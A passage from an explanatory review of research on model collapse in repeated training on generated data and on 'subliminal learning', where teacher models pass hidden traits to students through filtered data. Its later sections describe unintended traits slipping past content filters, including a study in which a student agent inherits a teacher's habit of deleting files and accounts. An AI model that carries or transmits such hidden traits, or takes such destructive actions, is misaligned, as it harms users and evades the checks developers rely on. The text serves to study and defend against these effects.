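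Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average variance over many chains now stays the same, but the random errors multiply. A 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original variance, so the variance shrinks in most chains and grows very large in a few. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a definition of collapse should describe what happens in a single chain, because developers cannot afford to train many chains and average the results.

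The mean also drifts, because each round starts from the previous round's fitted mean, which is slightly off. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this drift, not the loss of variance, makes the average error grow without limit in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem. Even this simple model therefore has two kinds of collapse with different causes.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2023 preprint and a 2024 article in *Nature*. They tested it on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

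The researchers then gave the model each 64-token passage in the training set and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They repeated the process for several generations, with five independent runs.

When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original articles, the models still learned part of the task but did worse than the model trained on real text. Their article describes this drop in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the preprint's graph as showing perplexity levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which fits a rise from 20 to 28 better. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

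Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with confused but relevant remarks on architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have generated.

The researchers' use of beam search may have sped up the decline. It kept the five most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing words at random, which favoured common text in every round, in addition to any losses from sampling. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

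### Adding data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that most studies of collapse discarded the old data after each round. On the web, generated text accumulates alongside human text, and developers can train on both.

They compared the two cases mathematically using linear regression, which predicts a number from d measured features, such as a delivery time from the distance and the size of the order. The first model learns from n real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². Each later model learns from answers that earlier models produced, with fresh noise added. The first model's error is:

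E₁ = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

After t rounds, the error depends on what happens to the data:

- If each new set replaces the old one, the error is E₁ × t.
- If each new set replaces the old ones but is as large as all of them together, the error is E₁ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), which grows slowly but without limit.
- If each new set joins the old ones, the error is E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first model's error.

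| Rounds | Replaced | Replaced by a larger set | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Adding each round's generated data to the existing training set keeps the error bounded, even though real examples eventually make up a tiny share of the data. Noise from the tenth round, for example, affects only a tenth of the training set, so it contributes only a hundredth as much to the squared error as it would if the model were trained on that round's data alone.

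The researchers found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. In every round they trained a new model from scratch, then had it generate as many stories as the original dataset contained. This table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data added | Round 4, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
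| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

A larger training set alone does not explain the advantage of adding data. When the researchers replaced the data with an equally large set of entirely new stories, GPT-2's loss still rose, to 2.18. Lowering the generator's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes it choose probable words more often, led to a much higher loss of 9.85 after ten rounds of replacement.

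GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment measures how errors build up over rounds, not how far the models depart from human writing. Rare cases may also disappear even if error stays bounded. In a parallel experiment with photographs of faces, adding data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the model no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

### Strong model collapse

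An error that stays at 1.64 times its starting value is not a good return on a hundred times as much data. With that many *real* examples, the error would have fallen to less than a hundredth of its starting value. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study this lost benefit. They consider a single round of training on a mixture of real and generated examples, in which the generated answers follow a slightly wrong rule. For a linear model with plenty of data, the error is approximately:

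error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the generated share, and c² measures how far the wrong rule is from the right one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error levels off at p²c² unless the generated share also shrinks towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this *strong model collapse* and warn that a generated share of even 1% can cause it.

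Suppose d is 100, and σ² and c² are both 1. With a million real examples, the error is 0.0001. If 10% of the examples are generated, the error is about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times as much. If 1% are generated, it is 0.0002, which is double the error with real data. With only 10,000 examples, that increase of 0.0001 would be hard to notice, because the first term alone is 0.01. A small share of generated data therefore matters mainly to developers who already have a lot of real data.

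Giving generated examples less weight in training does not solve model collapse. The best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to leaving them out.

The result holds only when c² is above zero. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so human writing could qualify, and perfect generated data would do no harm. The formula therefore covers simulated agents that always apply the wrong refund rule, but not agents that make scattered random mistakes.

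The experiments partly support this. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the gains from more data slowed and then stopped as the share of generated labels grew. In GPT-2 models trained on simple stories, generated text slowed the gains, and the researchers predicted, but did not observe, that the gains would eventually stop. When the training data was entirely generated, deeper GPT-2 models did better than shallower ones with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

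### Which assumptions are realistic

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In their theory, Shumailov and colleagues replace all the data in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep all the data from earlier rounds and assume that the generated answers contain random noise but no fixed bias. Dohmatob and colleagues also keep the real data, but assume a bias that never averages out. Error can therefore stay bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, even when additional data helps little, as Dohmatob and colleagues found.

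Schaeffer and colleagues weigh the research according to how developers pretrain large models, with more computation and data each time, better filtering, and generated text that accumulates alongside real text. They conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely. However, they expect models to lose rare cases, though they cannot estimate how many or how quickly, and they think scaling laws may change.

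Two of these researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the paper that proposed adding data, so they are not neutral judges of which assumptions are realistic. Their case against assuming total replacement is still strong for the public web, because training a model doesn't remove the older data. It is weaker for a company that fine-tunes on simulated conversations. The brake supplier might easily discard last quarter's conversations when it generates new ones, and collapse is worst when new data replaces old data this way.

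### Strong skills improve and weak ones decline

Keeping the data from every round and checking the answers may still leave a model with uneven abilities. Luo, Huang and colleagues reported this in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (July 2026) for models that write their own practice problems. In each round, they fine-tuned the same original model on all the data collected so far, and a stronger outside model checked the answers.

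The researchers measured individual skills with a method from educational testing that uses a student's pattern of right and wrong answers to infer which skills they have mastered. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on school maths problems it had written itself, its stronger skills, such as solving problems about money, improved, but some of its weaker ones, such as algebra and scheduling, declined. The researchers explain that a model left to choose its own problems writes too many of the kind it can already solve.

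Their remedy, KITE, identifies the weak skills and prompts for problems that require them. It then samples several answers to each problem and keeps the problems whose answers disagree moderately, since a model learns little from problems with no disagreement and those with too much may be too hard for it. On four reasoning tests, KITE raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 71.10 to 72.86, compared with 71.92 for human data and 71.45 for Self-Instruct. Because even Self-Instruct raised the average slightly, a developer who looked only at overall scores could miss a decline in particular skills.

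### Models that learn from each other

Most theory covers a single model that trains on its own output. Wu, Zhou and Su study groups of models in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (May 2026). They draw an arrow from one model to another whenever the second learns from the first. A stable source is real data or a model that nobody retrains. A model is unstable if it keeps retraining and no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source.

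A proof covering linear regression and a broader class of statistical models shows that a model collapses if it is unstable or if it learns, directly or through other models, from an unstable model. Collapse here means that the model's error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

Real data does not always protect a model from collapse under this rule. In one example, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on real data and the output of one of the three. The fourth model also collapses, even if most of its data is real, because the errors of the other three grow without limit and keep entering its training data.

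The supplier could create such a loop by retraining both its agent and a simulated customer on the conversations between them. Neither model would have a stable source, so both would collapse. If the supplier also included real chat records whenever it retrained the simulated customer, neither model would collapse under the theorem, because the real data would reach the agent through the simulated customer. These results apply to an unlimited number of rounds, so they do not show how much damage three or four rounds would do. The proofs also do not cover large language models.

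### Collapse as cultural evolution

Languages also pass from one generation of learners to the next. In laboratory studies of this process, people make an artificial language more regular as they pass it on. The language eventually becomes too simple to express much if they only have to learn it, but it keeps a systematic structure if they also have to communicate with it.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (May 2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu tested whether language models follow the same course. They ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, which became the only training data for the next generation. They fine-tuned from the same original model every time, so the decline could come only from the data.

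The researchers measured compositionality, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar grammatical structures, with higher scores meaning more consistency. It rose to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise could have come from cleaning up messy human text, so they repeated the experiment with perfectly regular artificial text. Compositionality still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

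The researchers also tried discarding 30% of the passages in each generation. Discarding them at random did not preserve compositionality. It lasted only when another model scored the passages and the researchers kept the best 70%. The scores measured how well a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether it was logically consistent, and whether a summary kept its meaning. A filter therefore has to test whether the text serves its purpose.

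Because of the early rise, a developer who checks after two or three rounds may find more orderly text and conclude that the method is working.

### Countermeasures

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, August 2026) lists several ways to slow or prevent collapse. Developers can keep a sufficient share of real data in every round and let the generator consider more candidate outputs, since very narrow choices remove rare ones. They can also use watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks, to find and filter out generated content. Another option is to adjust regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

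The review also describes warning signs: common words become more probable, the number of distinct word sequences falls, additional data brings smaller gains, and performance on rare subjects declines early. Developers can set limits for these measures and return to an earlier model when a new one crosses them.

Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible. A chain of models that has lost a rare complaint cannot recover it on its own, but a developer who saved the original data and the earlier model can start again. Xie and Hu also write that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse. This warning needs qualification because it comes from work such as Dohmatob and colleagues', which assumes that the generated data is systematically wrong.

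### When simulated conversations are at risk

The risk of model collapse from simulated-agent data depends on who generates the data, how many rounds of training there are, whether the developer keeps real data, and what the verifier checks.

In most of the training methods described earlier, a fixed teacher writes conversations for a student in a single round. The teacher is a stable source in Wu and colleagues' sense, so the student may copy its errors, but those errors do not grow from round to round. Rare cases can still be missing from the sample, and the teacher's systematic errors can still limit how much the student gains from more conversations.

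The risk is greater if the supplier trains each version of its agent on the previous version's successful conversations. In the earlier filtering example, one round with a perfect verifier cut the share of hard tasks from 50% to 18%. If the supplier then generates new tasks in the same proportions as the accepted ones, and the success rates do not change, that share falls to 4.7% in the second round and 1.1% in the third. Chance alone would remove hard tasks much more slowly.

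Simulated data has an advantage over web text here, because a developer can decide what each conversation is about. The supplier can put a complaint about counterfeit parts in a fixed list of scenarios and require five successful conversations about it in every round, rather than relying on one to turn up by chance among 100 conversations. Resampling can't remove a scenario from that list. However, the list doesn't preserve variety within each scenario, and after several rounds all five customers may complain in the same words.

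Real conversations are the best source of that variety, so the supplier should store its original chat records and include some of them each time it retrains. The studies do not establish what share is always enough. Keeping 10% limited the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, while in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression the real share could keep falling as long as the developer discarded nothing. If privacy rules prevent the supplier from keeping the records, it could use a fixed outside model to generate the conversations and label them as generated when storing them, so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

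Before the first round, the supplier should also set aside some real conversations about rare problems and never train on them. Testing every new version of the agent on these conversations would reveal worse performance on rare problems that doesn't show in the overall success rate. With only a few such conversations, one bad result could be chance, but a decline over several versions would be a reason to go back to an earlier agent and its data.

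## Traits and biases passed on through generated data

Even in a single round of training, a student can pick up habits from its teacher that nobody intended to pass on. How a developer can find them depends on where they show:

- A *visible error* appears in a single text. Anyone with the order record can see that a generated email gives the wrong delivery date.
- A *statistical bias* appears only across many texts. If 90% of the simulated angry customers are men, each conversation may look fine, and only counting reveals the pattern.
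- A *hidden trait* does not show in the content at all, however many texts a person reads, but the student still behaves differently after training on them.

### Gender bias over repeated rounds

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied how a statistical bias grows when a model trains on its own output. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on 27,752 real biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they gave the model the first 30 tokens of real biographies, had it write the rest, and trained it on the results.

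After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. For every profession, the researchers subtracted the share of women the model classified correctly from the share of men. They then combined the 28 differences into one gap, in percentage points. MMLU is the general knowledge test mentioned earlier.

| Training after the first round on real biographies | Gap at start | Gap at end | MMLU at start | MMLU at end |
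|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own continuations | 13.2 | 19.4 | 42.1% | 32.1% |
| Own continuations, restarting from the same model each round | 13.2 | 17.9 | 42.1% | 39.1% |
| Own biographies, written after seeing three real ones | 13.2 | 13.5 | 42.1% | 24.6% |
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 42.1% | 34.6% |

In the control condition (last row), repeated training alone did not widen the gap, though this condition has one round fewer than the others. When the model was trained on its own continuations, existing stereotypes grew stronger. It recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male ones at the start, and 43 points more often after five rounds.

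Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this, because the gap rose to 15.8 while the MMLU score barely changed. Their other evidence is weaker. Perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. The MMLU score fell almost as much with real biographies, so repeated training probably caused most of the decline.

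The gap between men and women can shrink because a model gets worse at recognising everyone, so a small gap does not prove that the model is fair. When the model wrote whole biographies from examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then shrank again, but by the end the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. The study covers one very small model and one kind of text, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

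### How subliminal learning works

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that models can pass on hidden traits through the data they generate, which they called *subliminal learning*.

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
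4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining numbers. This is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that the student named owls 48 percentage points more often after training than before. Cloud and colleagues also passed on broadly harmful behaviour through numbers, even after removing those with negative associations. The teacher and student had to come from the same starting model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

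In theory, a trait can pass from teacher to student because both start from the same weights. Training the teacher to have the trait moves its weights in some direction. When the student then learns to match the teacher's outputs, even on an unrelated task, its first small step tends to point partly in the same direction. In a model with different starting weights, the same step need not produce the trait.

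The proof covers only one training step, as Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They tested longer training on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, yet it read real digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

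The student's training steps pointed only very slightly towards better digit reading, but did so 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing a teacher language model to love an animal shifts its activations mostly in one direction. They also found that fine-tuning a student model on numbers the teacher wrote produces a similar shift in the student. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why a trait rarely carries over between them.

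### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

Gisler and colleagues tested whether one model can pass a trait to another through ordinary sentences, the kind of text that simulated offices produce. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. A teacher instructed to love dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to dolphins. A neutral copy of the model paraphrased the same sentences to train a second student for comparison.

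The dolphin teacher's student named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the neutral teacher's student. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

The researchers then gave the teachers sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The students' preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Frequent mentions of dolphins cannot explain this, because a student trained on a neutral teacher's versions of the same insults named dolphins as its favourite about as often as the untrained model did.

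The neutral teacher is the main strength of this design. The source sentences, filters and training procedure were the same for both students, so the teacher's instruction probably caused the difference. Subtle changes in meaning could still have passed the filters, since no one systematically checked the paraphrases by hand. A second judge and manual inspection found softened or reversed insults in at most 0.3% of the accepted sentences, which seems too few to explain such large effects.

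### The dispute over low-cost fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut in training. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which takes much less memory. The add-on's *rank* sets its capacity. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

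Five months later, Feng, Springer and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but low ranks need larger steps. With a suitable rate for each rank, students with the lowest-rank add-ons acquired the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

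Training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly when the data contained 500,000 different sequences, but it was much less effective with 10,000 sequences repeated 40 times. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier but is not necessary for it. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how strong the effect can become rather than what a typical developer would see.

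Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without one. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the prompt from training, so their results do not refute this finding. This dependence on the prompt offers little protection in practice, because a company will usually train its agent with the prompt it plans to use.

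None of this explains how the paraphrase experiment worked. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Gisler and colleagues used LoRA.

### Later replications and tests on agents

The effect varies greatly between models. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. They used LoRA throughout, so their work doesn't bear on that dispute. In the most extreme case, training on number sequences raised the share of answers in which Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician from 0.06% to 78%. Some other preferences became less common after training. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the sequences of a teacher model that preferred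 pandas from ordinary ones.

More complicated behaviour can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated requests. A student trained on the answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Some of these experiments gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than text alone.

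In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents that use tools. They trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results. After filtering out every plan that mentioned deletion, they trained a student model on the rest and gave it ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

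| Agent | Destructive action chosen first | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

In the first column, the agents only wrote a plan. In the second, they could investigate, and their actions took effect. The middle row controls for the format of the training data, so the rise above that row comes from the teacher's habit. But the first-column figure for the student of the deleting teacher is an average of three training runs whose results varied widely (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%).

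The trait may not be hidden in the strict sense, because a classifier that only counted words could perfectly separate the deleting teacher's plans from the original model's. The filter also removed 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans, so which tasks remained may itself have carried information. The paper's closest test to ordinary conversations used scripted dialogues about computer tasks. The student chose the most permissive file setting first in 2 of 26 cases, and the original model never did, but this difference could be chance.

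### When one model plays everyone

If simulated people such as Marta, Tomasz and the supplier all run on one model, a bias in that model can affect all of them despite their different personas, and persona collapse makes them even more alike. Their agreement is then not evidence that a pattern is realistic. If the same model also acts as the judge, it may accept the pattern as normal.

A student model picks up hidden traits mainly from the model that writes the text it learns to produce. In conversation training, this is usually the model playing the assistant. A student trained on whole office documents learns from every simulated employee.

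Using a different base model for the student is the best-supported defence against hidden traits. Models with different names don't always qualify, because many are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Even a different base model gives incomplete protection. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, and they describe other experiments in which answers to ordinary requests carried a preference across models, apparently through faint clues in the meaning of the answers. Dang and colleagues saw destructive choices rise from 16.2% to 25.5% when a Qwen student learned from the Llama teacher, although the rate fell to 3.6% in one of the three runs. A different base model doesn't protect against statistical bias, which any student can learn from the text.

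Mixing several generators should weaken habits that only one of them has, but none of these experiments tested this. Models that learned the same stereotypes will still reinforce each other. Dilution may also fail in a very large dataset. If one generator writes half of a million examples, that is still 500,000, the amount at which Feng and colleagues saw strong transfer at every rank they tested. If the developer records which model wrote each text, comparing the generators' output can also reveal biases that only one of them has.

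Changing the training method is less dependable. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised the student for departing from the original model's output early in training. For students trained on worked maths solutions, this cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points and kept most of the improvement in maths. But it barely helped in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, and Feng and colleagues found that other penalties on change strengthened transfer.

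Developers therefore need to test the student as well as the data. Dang and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and the student in ambiguous situations. The brake supplier could give its agent late orders where a refund, a replacement or a question would all be reasonable, and repeat each case with only the customer's name changed. It could also train a second student on another model's answers to the same requests and look for differences. Direct questions are not enough, because many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

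Such tests find only the habits that someone thinks to look for. The supplier would also have to repeat the tests on each new version of the agent before releasing it to customers, because training runs on similar data can turn out so differently.
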